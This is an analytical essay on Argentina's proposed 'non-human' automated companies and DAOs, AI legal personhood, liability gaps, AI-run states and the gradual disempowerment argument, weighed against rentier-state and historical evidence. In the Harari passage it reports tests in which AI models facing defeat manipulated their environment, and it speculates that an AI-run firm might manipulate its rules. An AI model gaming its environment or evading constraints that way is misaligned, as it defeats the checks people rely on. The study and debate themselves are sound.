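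LoPucki's main argument is that states and countries compete to register companies, which brings in fees and legal work, so they have a reason to offer the rules that founders want. A company can register in one place and trade in another. If a country bans companies run by software, they can register in a country that welcomes them and still trade in the first, which loses the income from registering them. LoPucki expected these companies to prosper first in crime, because the threat of prison does not deter a program.

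But a country does not have to let every foreign company trade there on the same terms. It could require any company that opens a bank account or employs people there to name a responsible human, wherever the company is registered. This would work better against a haulage firm, which needs lorries and depots, than against a business that sells software and takes payment in cryptocurrency. LoPucki is therefore probably right about registration but too pessimistic about controlling what companies do.

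Argentina has since begun to compete in the way he described. An official close to the minister behind its new companies bill told elDiarioAR (*El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria*) that the government wants AI developers to choose Argentina when they set up their companies. He compared the bill with laws in Wyoming, Vermont and the Marshall Islands. Wyoming and the Marshall Islands are also known for low taxes. The official's example of a company was one that would need no lorries, an algorithm that writes news articles and that a newspaper could hire.

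### Argentina's "non-human corporation"

At the end of May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's Senate a bill to replace the companies law in force since 1972. Most of the bill concerns ordinary matters such as digital records and shareholders' meetings, but the two new kinds of company it would create attracted attention abroad.

The May 2026 draft of Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026) defines an automated company as one that pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its ordinary operation. The company's founding documents must declare this, and its name must include the word "Automatizada". The draft also covers the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), which runs at least partly on rules built into a technical protocol, such as a program on a blockchain. A DAO's members can hold their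 shares as digital tokens.

Milei described companies in which human shareholders "may participate, but are not required". Under the draft, a company still needs an administrator and at least one shareholder, which can be another company. If the administrator is itself a company, it must appoint one human to do the job permanently, and both are liable for what that person does. Administrators may let AI make their decisions, but they remain responsible for configuring the system and supervising its results.

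Other accounts of the bill conflict on this point. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* reports that computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires read the version sent to the Senate as allowing AI agents to fill a whole board. That conflicts with the draft, which allows only human beings and legal persons to be administrators. Corporate lawyers cited in CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* said an automated company would need a human administrator.

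Under Argentina's bill, a DAO needs a promoter to set it up and a human legal representative for anything that requires a person to act. The promoter has unlimited liability for debts incurred in forming and registering the DAO, but the DAO takes over those debts once it is registered. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) says the bill needs "a human on the hook for its debts", but this is true only until registration. After that, the DAO pays its debts from its own assets, and its representative is liable only for deliberate harm, abuse of his powers, or breaking the law, the company's rules or his instructions.

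Suppose Tolland moves to Argentina and becomes Tolland Automatizada. Its loading system stores two chemicals together that should be kept apart, starting a fire that does £5 million of damage to a neighbour's warehouse. Tolland is uninsured and has only £1 million, which the neighbour can collect. The shareholders owe nothing beyond what they agreed to invest. The neighbour can recover the other £4 million only by showing that the administrator was at fault, for example because he never checked how the system stored chemicals, or that the owners misused the company, for example to break the law.

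The neighbour would face the same shortfall in compensation if a human forklift driver had made the mistake at a Tolland with ordinary staff and the same assets. Limited liability has always shifted some losses onto outsiders. But with a staffed firm, the neighbour could also question the driver, her supervisor and whoever wrote the safety rules, and one of them might be at fault. The automated firm may have only one administrator, who knows little about the loading system.

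### Milei's case and Harari's

Milei argued in the *Financial Times* on 4 June that AI systems that use independent judgement in unpredictable surroundings cannot exist without limited liability, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. He compared his plan to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602, and said that limited liability had made the Industrial Revolution possible. He also cited a 2023 ruling by a federal court in California that a DAO called bZx could count as a general partnership, which would make its members personally liable for its debts.

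The bZx ruling creates a real problem, because few people will join an organisation if they could lose their homes over one mistake by its software. But the ruling exposed human members to liability. An AI system has no home to lose, so limited liability protects the people or companies that invest in it. Milei's argument therefore supports giving investors in AI companies the protection that other investors already have, but not removing the people who run those companies.

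The historian Yuval Noah Harari answered Milei in the same newspaper four days later. He warned that legal personhood would give AI agents access to financial, economic and political systems, and that a country full of such companies could become an "AI-state". He also used Milei's comparison with the Dutch East India Company against him, noting that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and ruled the region as a private empire. According to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, Harari argued that a human chief executive fears bankruptcy for the company and prison for himself, but an AI could fear only bankruptcy. Harari cited tests in which AI models facing defeat in a contest manipulated their surroundings to avoid it. An AI-run company facing insolvency might similarly manipulate the rules it operates under.

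Harari's argument applies better to Milei's description than to the draft, because under the draft prosecutors could still charge a human administrator who broke the law on purpose. The argument is more convincing about harm that nobody intended. At a human-run firm, fear of prison also deters many people before anything goes wrong. For example, an accountant may refuse to sign false figures. An automated company might have only one person with that fear, and he can't refuse to go along with something he doesn't notice.

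Milei replied that a legal category would make AI-run organisations easier to regulate, because regulators would have a named company to deal with instead of hidden software. That seems right for companies that register. However, the bill requires a DAO's members to identify themselves, and the presidential spokesperson's office said DAOs that prefer to stay anonymous could continue outside the scheme without its legal benefits. The organisations that most need regulating may well choose to stay anonymous.

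### What Congress has done

On 24 June the minister for deregulation, Federico Sturzenegger, defended the bill before Senate committees, saying there was no reason to think that such companies would be less safe (Ybarra 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The bill stalled until 11 August, when the government's allies revived the debate in committee (Ybarra 2026, *Senado*). That month their leader in the Senate, Patricia Bullrich, announced that they would change the bill to require automated companies to have responsible humans.

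The bill was still in committee in late September. Infobae's *Además de las leyes de Ludopatía I y II* (2026) and Perfil's *Vandalismo rural y bullying* report that the Senate voted on primary elections, gambling and rural vandalism in its last ordinary session of the year, in late November. There is no sign that it voted on the companies bill. The ordinary period ended on 30 November, and until the next one begins, Milei's government decides what Congress may consider in any extraordinary session. The lower house also has a separate bill on automated companies and DAOs, Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, whose title includes "human responsibility".

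Competition between jurisdictions has so far produced an attractive offer but no company without people. Even a government that wants to be first included a human administrator in its draft, and its allies answered criticism by promising to make the human role clearer. LoPucki could reply that a weak requirement is enough for his purposes, since one paid signatory would satisfy it.

### Laws against AI personhood

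Some US states, by contrast, have passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, along with animals, objects and features of the natural environment. In 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from granting legal personhood to AI or recognising it.

Under these laws, a court can't treat a program as the owner of a bank account, but a company can still own the account and let the program decide how to spend the money, because the company was already a legal person before it used any AI. Bayern's route, if it works at all, therefore works as well in Idaho as anywhere else. Utah has one of these laws and is also one of several states with a legal framework that lets businesses experiment with AI, according to a researcher quoted by CNA.

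A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems non-sentient, denying them personhood, and barring them from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. Such a ban would rule out a board of AI agents, but Tolland's two directors could still sign what the planning system drafts, since they would hold the offices. To prevent that, a legislature would have to regulate how directors reach their decisions, which is much harder than checking who they are because directors have always relied on advice.

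### Who answers for the harm

Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when an AI system does something that would deserve blame, but nobody can fairly be blamed for it. The lawyer Pablo Serdán sees a practical version of this in the Argentine bill. In Pessarini's *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*, he asks how a court could establish malice or negligence when algorithms, which have no will, made the decisions. Even if the company had registered a responsible human, he thinks it would be difficult to trace the fault to that person.

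For such cases, List proposed in the 2021 paper comparing AI with group agents that regulators should allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, or if somebody has accepted liability for them in advance, or both. Besides pursuing goals, a moral agent in this sense can judge whether an action is right and act on that judgement, and has the knowledge and control it needs to do so. List thinks some corporations already qualify and an AI system might.

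The liability condition is the easier one to apply. The bill draws on a paper by Emiliano Kargieman, head of the satellite company Satellogic, whose proposal came close to meeting that condition. Pessarini reports that Kargieman wanted supervisory bodies, insurance, a committee of people who share liability, and a switch to turn the company off, and that the government's bill specifies none of these. If Tolland had needed £10 million of insurance before its system could handle chemicals, the neighbour would have been paid in full. The insurer would also have had a reason to inspect the system, and to charge more if nobody at Tolland understood it.

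The moral condition raises more doubts. The Buenos Aires computer scientists point out that nobody can guarantee that today's AI systems will always follow the rules they are given. A regulator could therefore not be sure that a system that reasons well about right and wrong in tests will act on that reasoning in a depot. A moral agent may also have no money. Even if Tolland's loading system were fit to be blamed for the fire, blaming it would not pay for rebuilding the warehouse, so the moral condition does little for victims unless somebody also accepts liability.

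The philosophers Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The Risks of Autonomous Machines*, question whether there is any responsibility gap to fill. They argue that either nobody deserves blame for the harm, as with some accidents, or the blame belongs indirectly to designers, manufacturers or regulators. In their view, the real problem is a "control gap", which exists when a machine poses more risk than is morally acceptable. On this account, List's proposal puts too much weight on who is held responsible after the fire, and a regulator should first ask whether the loading system was safe enough to use.

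That is a good reason not to let a company buy permission to take any risk it can insure. But courts would still need liability rules to decide who pays when a system that meets the safety standard burns down a warehouse. The European Commission withdrew its planned directive on AI liability in October 2025 because governments could not agree, PYMNTS reports.

Keeping a human responsible in name only is also risky. The Buenos Aires researchers warn that if the people responsible are too far removed from the consequences of automated decisions, they may have an incentive to supervise less. A director who earns £500 a month and has no assets can pay little compensation, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to help him understand 40,000 decisions a week. He may take the blame for a system he could not have controlled.

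### States with AI officials

States are legal persons under international law, and they are even harder to end than companies. A state remains the same legal person when its government changes, including through a coup. In 1917 Federico Tinoco seized power in Costa Rica. He fell two years later, and the restored government cancelled contracts that his regime had made with British-owned businesses. Britain objected, and the dispute went to William Howard Taft, the US Chief Justice, as arbitrator. He ruled in 1923 that Tinoco's government had acted for Costa Rica even though it had come to power unconstitutionally and Britain had never recognised it. (He largely rejected Britain's claims for other reasons.)

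International law treats a state as the same legal person after its form of government changes, because otherwise a state could escape its debts through a revolution. Aristotle, by contrast, thought that a new form of government made a new city. The legal reasoning would also apply to the president who replaced his 50,000 officials with AI. His state would still be bound by its treaties, and would be responsible if his systems broke one on his orders. The state might by then be a different agent, or only the president's instrument, but other countries could still bring claims against the same legal person.

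The usual test for statehood comes from the Montevideo Convention of 1933, under which a state should have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. The convention doesn't require the government to consist of human beings, so a government of AI systems that kept order and collected taxes could probably meet that condition. The state would still need someone to sign treaties, and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties refers to "a person or persons" whom a state authorises to represent it, which probably means human beings. A state could meet this requirement with one ambassador, much as an Argentine DAO could with one representative.

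The requirement that a state have a permanent population gives people only limited protection. It would stop a company from filling an uninhabited island with servers and having it recognised as a new state. But the population doesn't have to vote, hold office or work, and it can be very small (Tuvalu has about 10,000 people). A country whose citizens had lost all influence over their government would still meet the requirement as long as they went on living there.

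An existing state might keep its statehood even after all its residents had left. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, considering countries that rising seas may make uninhabitable, advised that a state would not necessarily cease to exist if it lost one of its constituent elements. The court was trying to protect the people of those countries, who could keep their state after losing their land, and was not considering a government that could operate without people. But a state run by AI might one day rely on the same opinion after its last residents had left.

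## Why organisations may treat people worse when they need them less

A state could keep its legal standing while its residents lost all influence over it, and they could then only hope that it treated them well. Kulveit told Filan that people have some bargaining power as long as organisations rely on human brains for their thinking. Without that power, he thinks that by default they would probably stop being treated well.

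An organisation's good treatment of people is instrumental when it treats them well because it needs their work, taxes, votes or service. Tolland Freight pays small hauliers within ten days partly because its founder thought this was decent, and partly because hauliers who are paid on time will answer the phone during a snowstorm. If Tolland buys driverless lorries, only the founder's principle will remain as a reason to pay promptly.

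The argument has four premises:

1. Much of the good treatment that people get from firms and states is instrumental.
2. AI lowers what people contribute to these organisations.
3. People's bargaining power falls along with their contribution.
4. Nothing else fully replaces the bargaining power they lose.

If all four premises are true, organisations will treat people worse even if nobody wishes them harm and there is more wealth than ever. The third is mostly arithmetic, so it is a good place to start.

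### Bargaining with an organisation that can manage alone

Suppose an organisation makes 100 a year with people's cooperation and 20 without it. Cooperation is worth 80, and if the two sides split this equally, people get 40. Years later, AI lets the organisation make 300 a year with people's cooperation and 290 without it. Cooperation is now worth only 10, so people get 5, an eighth of what they got before, even though output has tripled.

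People's income = (output with people − output without people) ÷ 2

Total output matters only through this difference. People can therefore become more productive and still earn less, if the organisation's ability to do without them grows faster. The reverse can happen on the way there:

| | With people | Without people | People get | Organisation keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
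| AI mostly helps people | 200 | 60 | 70 | 130 |
| AI can nearly replace people | 300 | 290 | 5 | 295 |

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, sketch a similar path for wages, which grow at first and then collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks. Rising wages are therefore poor evidence for or against the argument, since wages would also rise if AI went on helping people and never replaced them.

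The equal split is an assumption. If many firms competed for the same workers, people might get nearly all of the 80 and later nearly all of the 10, but their income would still fall. What people can do if they leave matters more. If they could make 30 by working for themselves with their own AI tools, they would turn down the 5, and the organisation would lose little. But they would need land, energy and computers, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI-run businesses could outbid them for these.

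The example also shows that being needed is not enough to secure good treatment. In several Gulf states, migrants do most of the work but have few rights, while citizens whose labour matters much less receive generous benefits. The economy needs migrants as a group, but an employer can easily replace any one of them, and migrants have little freedom to organise. The third premise is therefore true of people who can withhold their contribution, but those who can't may have had little bargaining power to lose.

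### How economies, cultures and states depend on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* applies this reasoning to whole societies. It starts from the premise that economies, cultures and states are now "fairly aligned" with people, meaning that they broadly produce what people want. People steer them partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But the paper argues that much of the alignment is implicit, because these systems cannot function without human work and thought. This is easy to overlook because every economy and state so far has needed people.

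People are both the economy's workers and its customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century. A stranger on another continent grows coffee for you because you have money, and you probably have money because you work. If AI takes over the work, people stop earning wages, and businesses have less reason to make what people want.

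The second premise may start to come true before AI can do a job well. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people and firms have less reason to invest in skills they expect AI to take over. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, adds that young people would have fewer skilled people to learn from. If nobody trains as a dispatcher because everyone expects AI to take over the job, Tolland will have to automate dispatch even if its AI is mediocre.

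Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome and a terrible one. In the mild one, relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but have less and less influence over the economy. The 5 in the bargaining example might even buy more than the 40 did, if AI makes most goods cheap. In the terrible one, absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford basic necessities because AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy. Food might become a luxury even if entertainment were almost free. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could end in human extinction.

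Culture depends on people because ideas, habits and stories have needed human minds to spread. A harmful ideology can spread for a long time, but if it ruins the communities that adopt it, fewer people are left to pass it on. This limit weakens once AI systems can write, select and pass on ideas among themselves. As an early example, Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", an emotionally volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the data used to train later models. Models from other companies then adopted the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

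The Sydney example shows that AI systems can carry a piece of culture, but not that culture can continue without a human audience, because Sydney spread mainly through people who found it fascinating. The paper's comparison with Indigenous cultures in North America is more convincing. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists produce more elaborate work and reach more people, yet their cultures have little influence over the states in which they live. Human culture as a whole could flourish in the same way and become just as marginal.

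States need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and run the courts. They also rely on most people obeying the law without being forced. A government that mistreats the people it recruits soldiers from risks losing the army's support. AI could supply the revenue and security that people now provide, and could predict protests and break them up before they grow. If AI systems drafted and interpreted the laws, people might need an AI to understand their own rights.

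Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions will come to see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and rationally remove it. For example, an appeal to a benefits office might take six weeks and cost £400 if a human panel hears it, while an AI could review the case for a few pence. The office would save money by abolishing the panels, but people who thought the AI was wrong would then have nobody to complain to. Whether this is rational depends on which costs the office counts. Australia's Robodebt scheme also seemed to save money until people took the government to court.

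### How one loss leads to another

These systems may not keep each other in check. If the economy stops providing for people, for instance, the state could tax AI companies and share out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would move the problem to the state. People would depend on the state for income and lose the economic power they once had over it. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from AI companies and pays every adult £1,500 a month. A citizen who organises a protest now risks her income, while the government would lose very little if she stopped paying tax.

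A state that protects people from manipulative AI content needs the power to decide what they may see, and it can misuse that power. Giving voters more control over the state doesn't help much if AI-written propaganda shapes what they vote for. AI companies can spend their growing profits on influencing laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

Tobacco also shows that the other systems can recover. Over 40% of American adults smoked in the mid-1960s, and only a little over one in ten do now. Doctors, courts, voters and campaigners eventually beat a rich industry that had influenced politics and culture. The paper claims only that influence between systems can work in either direction, not that it always harms people. But the tobacco companies could not replace the doctors and voters who opposed them, or do without customers. Anyone making the argument about AI companies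 would need to show that they differ in these respects, and that the damage would spread faster than people could respond.

The argument also assumes that AI keeps improving as organisations come to need people less. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all combine uninterrupted technical progress with a steady loss of human power. Mass unemployment could interrupt the progress by causing unrest or by leaving too few customers to pay for new data centres. Carvalho thinks that if AI and robots replaced people, output could shrink dramatically instead of growing rapidly. That might slow the replacement, but a depression would also harm people.

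### What oil money does to governments

Nobody has yet observed a state that runs on AI, so Kulveit looks at what political scientists call rentier states. These states get much of their income from selling natural resources such as oil or minerals, so they depend less on their citizens' work and taxes. If states treat citizens well largely because they need them, rentier states should treat their citizens worse.

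Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested part of this prediction with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. Ross found that states that exported more oil tended to be more authoritarian, even after accounting for other factors. The effect was not limited to the Middle East and was stronger in poor countries, according to a summary in *the paradox of plenty and democracy* (Developing World Politics, 2012). The study found tentative support for several causes. Oil money lets a government keep taxes low and buy loyalty, and it pays for security forces. It can also make a country rich without moving its people into the kinds of jobs and education that usually help them to organise.

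Comparisons between countries can mislead, however, because bad government may itself cause reliance on oil if a country fails to develop any other industry. Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) therefore compared countries with their own past, using data going back to 1800. It found no resource curse. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, only eight seemed to become less democratic as their resource income grew. Nineteen showed the opposite pattern, and 26 showed no clear pattern.

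In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and found two problems. First, Haber and Menaldo had no control group in this comparison. Most oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil democratised further and faster. Second, for most of the period, oil could hardly have affected governments. No country produced significant amounts before 1918, and until the 1970s a handful of Western companies kept most of the profits. Then governments nationalised the industry. By one estimate, their share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

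The timing fits this explanation. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. When Andersen and Ross counted as producers only countries with more than $500 of oil income per person, the others were five times as likely to become democracies.

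The size of the effect is less certain. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person was associated with a one-point fall over five years on a 100-point scale of democracy. The fall was 4.7 points when they assumed that oil's effect changed in 1984 instead of 1980. Oil alone explained only about 3% of the variation in oil producers' scores after 1984. Andersen and Ross think these models understate oil's effect, because other studies had found that oil helps dictatorships survive but has no average effect on democracies. They also admit that they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause.

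A later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), again found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Latin America is an exception. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning found that its oil-rich countries had been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that its dictatorships were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. Dunning argues that the rich have less to fear from democracy when the government can pay for schools and hospitals with oil money instead of taxes on the rich. Money from AI could have the same effect in a very unequal country.

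On balance, the evidence supports a modest version of the first premise. Dictatorships became harder to remove when governments gained a large income that didn't depend on their citizens. The evidence also suggests that the effect depends heavily on who receives the money. A government whose firms rent all their AI from abroad might collect little of the profit, and would be more like an oil state before the 1970s than after.

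The evidence is about political rights more than living standards. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which give their citizens free schooling and health care. Rulers there have mostly used oil money to keep citizens content while allowing them little say. If AI-rich states followed their example, people might be comfortable but powerless, which is closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment.

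### Norway and Australia

Filan objected that Norway has a lot of oil and Australia has huge mines, yet both are democracies. Kulveit answered that such countries typically had decent institutions before they became rich in resources, so they may have developed differently. He expects a tendency across many countries and doesn't think single exceptions are strong evidence against it.

The reply is reasonable, and it fits the finding that oil has no average effect on democracies. But it also makes the argument less worrying for much of the world. If Norway fared well because it had democratic institutions before it had oil, today's democracies might fare well too, since they will have had their institutions for decades or centuries before AI replaces most of their workers.

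However, oil reduced only the Norwegian government's need for its citizens' taxes. It still needed them to teach in schools, staff the ministries and serve in the army, and most Norwegians kept working in other industries and paying tax. AI could replace people in all of these roles at once. Norway's experience therefore shows that a democracy can survive when its government gains a large income from elsewhere, but not whether one would survive if its government needed nobody.

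### Soldiers, taxpayers and the vote

History offers another test, because states' need for their people has varied. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their people because they needed taxes and soldiers from them. A king who wants many willing soldiers, and regular taxes to pay them, has to offer something in return.

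Some historical episodes fit this pattern well. In 1918, near the end of a war for which it had conscripted millions, Britain gave the vote to almost all men over 21, and to men aged 19 or over who had served in the war. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 19-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. The French crown called the national assembly of the three estates in 1789 because it was almost bankrupt, after collecting taxes for 175 years without calling one.

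Other cases don't fit. Britain extended the vote three times in the nineteenth century, when it had a small volunteer army. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without asking them to fight. Japan introduced conscription in 1873 and fought major wars against China and Russia, but most of its men could not vote until 1925. A mass army therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a broad right to vote, though it may have helped people who were already demanding one.

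The argument also depends on people losing rights when a state needs them less, but the historical record is more reassuring on this point. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from anybody. As with oil and democracy, being needed may help people win rights that they can keep after they are no longer needed. But both countries still needed their people's work and taxes, so these cases also test only one kind of dependence.

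Carvalho mentions one group that did lose its position, the samurai. After 1868, Japan's new government no longer needed them, because peasants with modern rifles could defeat the best swordsmen in the world. Within a decade it had ended their hereditary payments and banned most of them from wearing swords in public. The samurai were a privileged minority, and most Japanese people probably gained from their fall, so the example is weak evidence about whether society as a whole would suffer. But it shows how quickly a state can drop people whose contribution has lost its value, even when centuries of custom support their position.

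Schools are a more doubtful example. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that states invested in education because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Agustina Paglayan, whom they cite, argues that many states built mass schooling after civil conflicts to teach children obedience. If so, a state that no longer needed workers might still keep its schools, but to keep teaching obedience rather than to benefit the pupils.

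People have also gained concessions because they could cause trouble. Carvalho argues that advanced economies built their welfare states to head off the threat of socialist revolution. In the bargaining example, if people could do 40 worth of damage through riots and blockades, the organisation would make 250 without their cooperation instead of 290. Cooperation would then be worth 50, and people would get 25 instead of 5. This kind of power doesn't depend on people being useful, so it could survive automation in the workplace, but cheap surveillance and robot police would end it.

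### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays, takes its name and main idea from the resource curse. Drago and Laine argue that once AI can do nearly all work, states and companies will no longer have an incentive to care about ordinary people. Since the industrial revolution, a strong state has needed good schools and efficient markets, so what was good for the state was usually good for its people too, but AI would end this coincidence. In an earlier essay of the same name, Drago predicted that the outcome would be locked in within one to five years of AI becoming better and cheaper than people at most work.

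*The Intelligence Curse* warns that powerful people and organisations may neglect everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues allow for this too, but they think even the powerful might lose control, because nobody would be able to follow what the AI systems were doing. Someone confident that AI will obey its owners could accept the first account and reject this part of the second.

Drago told the Limitless Podcast that powerful actors would have strong economic incentives to stop caring, though they would not be guaranteed to do so. These incentives matter more when competition enforces them strongly. A haulage firm that pays more than it has to may go out of business, but a rich state that supports people it doesn't need rarely ceases to exist. Suppose two states each make 300, and one spends 60 on its people while the other spends 5, leaving them with 240 and 295. The difference hardly matters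 if they live in peace, but it might matter a great deal after twenty years of an arms race. The first premise may therefore be more dangerous in a hostile world than in a peaceful one, even with the same AI.

### Keeping influence as owners and voters

Critics have most reason to doubt the fourth premise, because work is not people's only source of power. In the bargaining example, people owned no share of the organisation. Suppose they own 20% of it. Before AI, they get 40 for their cooperation and 12 as their share of the organisation's 60, for a total of 52. After AI, they get 5 for their cooperation and 59 as their share of the organisation's 295. Their total rises to 64, so they are better off even though their work has become almost worthless.

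This depends on which people own the shares. Someone with no savings gets only part of the 5. Ownership also has to last, and Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who doubts that owning assets will keep people powerful while the economy is growing fast. England's landed aristocrats owned most of the country's wealth at the start of the industrial revolution, but they lost power to the entrepreneurs who built the factories. Many aristocrats stayed rich for another century, though, so their decline suggests that passive owners lose influence, but not that they end up poor.

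People could also keep their votes, which would give governments another reason to need them. In its case for A-corps, *How to Count AIs* responds to the worry about disempowerment by arguing that people will still vote, choose their representatives and regulate AI. The reply has merit, because a prime minister who wants to win the next election needs millions of voters, even if the treasury doesn't need them as taxpayers.

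Pensioners show how well votes can protect people. They do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet pensions are among the largest items in the budgets of rich democracies. But pensioners don't rely only on their own votes. Most workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves, so they vote for pensions too. If nobody's work were needed, plenty of voters would want support, but there would be no large group of taxpayers who identified with them and whom the state had to avoid upsetting.

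Kulveit and colleagues think elections might continue but have less and less influence, as politicians rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them. A government would also risk less by ignoring voters or restricting their rights, since a general strike would no longer do much harm. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that institutional solutions alone would not be stable, because the incentive to neglect people would already be affecting behaviour while the institutions were still being built.

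The vote is therefore probably people's best protection, but it has never been their only one. In every democracy so far, a government that cancelled an election also had to worry that workers would strike, taxpayers would refuse to pay and soldiers would disobey orders.

### AI that does what people ask

Another objection is that if every AI system does what its user wants, and users don't want to lose their influence, the systems should help them keep it. They could warn a voter that a law would weaken her position, or show a government where its policies are leading.

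Kulveit and colleagues reply that aligning individual systems isn't enough, because society can drift away from what people want even while each system follows its instructions. Tolland's planning system may serve the company's directors perfectly and, for that very reason, stop paying hauliers promptly once Tolland can manage without them. If a thousand firms do the same, the hauliers are worse off even though every system is aligned with its owner. The directors may also be unhappy if their region becomes poor, but none of them could prevent it alone.

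This answer holds for people who have no AI of their own, or only a weak one. It is less convincing for outcomes that are bad for nearly everyone, including the directors. People sometimes solve such problems by agreeing on common rules, and good advice from AI should make that easier. So the disagreement is partly about whether AI would help people cooperate faster than it helped firms and states compete. There is little evidence on this so far.

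### Whether institutions serve people now

Other critics accept most of the argument but say that economies and states already serve a small minority, so AI can't be what breaks their connection with everyone else. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed changes in US policy between 1981 and 2002 with what different groups wanted. They found that when a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost.

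If that is right, people have less influence to lose than *Gradual Disempowerment* assumes, and the institutions that should correct the problem are weaker. But the same research supports the first premise. Gilens and Page also noted that ordinary citizens often got the policies they wanted because the rich happened to want them too. Some of this agreement probably exists because the rich need healthy, educated workers and customers with money. People would lose that kind of protection if AI did the work.

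The paper's claim that institutions are "fairly aligned" is hard to check because there is no agreed way to measure it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of national output, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that even within military AI, researchers still need a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment. Without one, people can interpret the same facts as either decline or ordinary change.

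The bargaining example suggests measuring how much an organisation would lose if people stopped cooperating. Strikes already provide some of this information. If a port loses 80% of its traffic when the dockers walk out, they have a strong bargaining position, whatever their wages. If it loses only 3% in a strike ten years later, their position has collapsed, even if their pay has risen every year and the port treats them better than ever.

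## Whether AI representatives and institutions can protect individuals

The dockers would have been better off if someone had warned them, while a strike could still hurt the port, that it was becoming able to operate without them. Rich people and large firms pay advisers to notice this kind of change. AI could make such advice affordable for everyone through an AI representative, a system that acts for one person and is aligned with that person's interests.

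Ryan Greenblatt made the strongest case that AI representatives can protect individuals in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* in 2025. He thinks they would remove most of the danger if everyone had one as good as anyone else's before losing power. A representative could invest a person's savings as skilfully as a large fund does, and could warn shareholders or voters who were about to lose control of a company or a democracy. People already have some wealth and votes, and on this view they mainly need help using them well.

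An AI representative that secretly favours the company that built it would be worse than none. Greenblatt therefore proposes requiring AI companies to let other firms retrain their models, supervised by independent inspectors, so that many firms could compete to offer the most loyal version. He spent only about an hour and a half on the proposal, and he worries more about AI systems with their own aims.

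One reader of Greenblatt's post objected that AI's help would reach individuals too late. While AI is mediocre, skilled staff at large firms and ministries will use it best. By the time it is so good that the user's skill doesn't matter, those organisations won't need ordinary people. This would be a serious problem if AI became good at everything at once. But if it improves at different rates in different fields, it might be able to explain a contract or a tax law to a lorry driver years before it can drive his lorry.

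### Firms and states would have representatives too

Kulveit replied in June 2025 that AI representatives, which he and his co-authors had recommended developing, would help somewhat but would not solve the problem. His first point is that others besides individuals would have them too. It would be strange if every citizen had a loyal AI and the US government had none, so anyone who expects only individuals to gain has to explain what would stop others from having them.

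As an illustration, Kulveit supposes that individuals now have 60% of the world's agency, corporations 20% and states 20%. Suppose AI then doubles the power of individuals and multiplies that of corporations and states by six:

| | Power now | Multiplied by | Power later | Share later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 60 | 2 | 120 | one third |
| Corporations | 20 | 6 | 120 | one third |
| States | 20 | 6 | 120 | one third |

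Each person can do twice as much as before, yet individuals' share of total agency has fallen from a clear majority to a third. They would lose their majority once AI strengthened the others more than 1.5 times as much as it strengthened individuals. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how to measure agency in units. A falling share matters only when individuals compete with the others for something. A representative that helps a woman with her tax return is just as useful to her however strong Tolland Freight has become, but if she and Tolland want the same plot of land, the outcome depends only on their relative strength.

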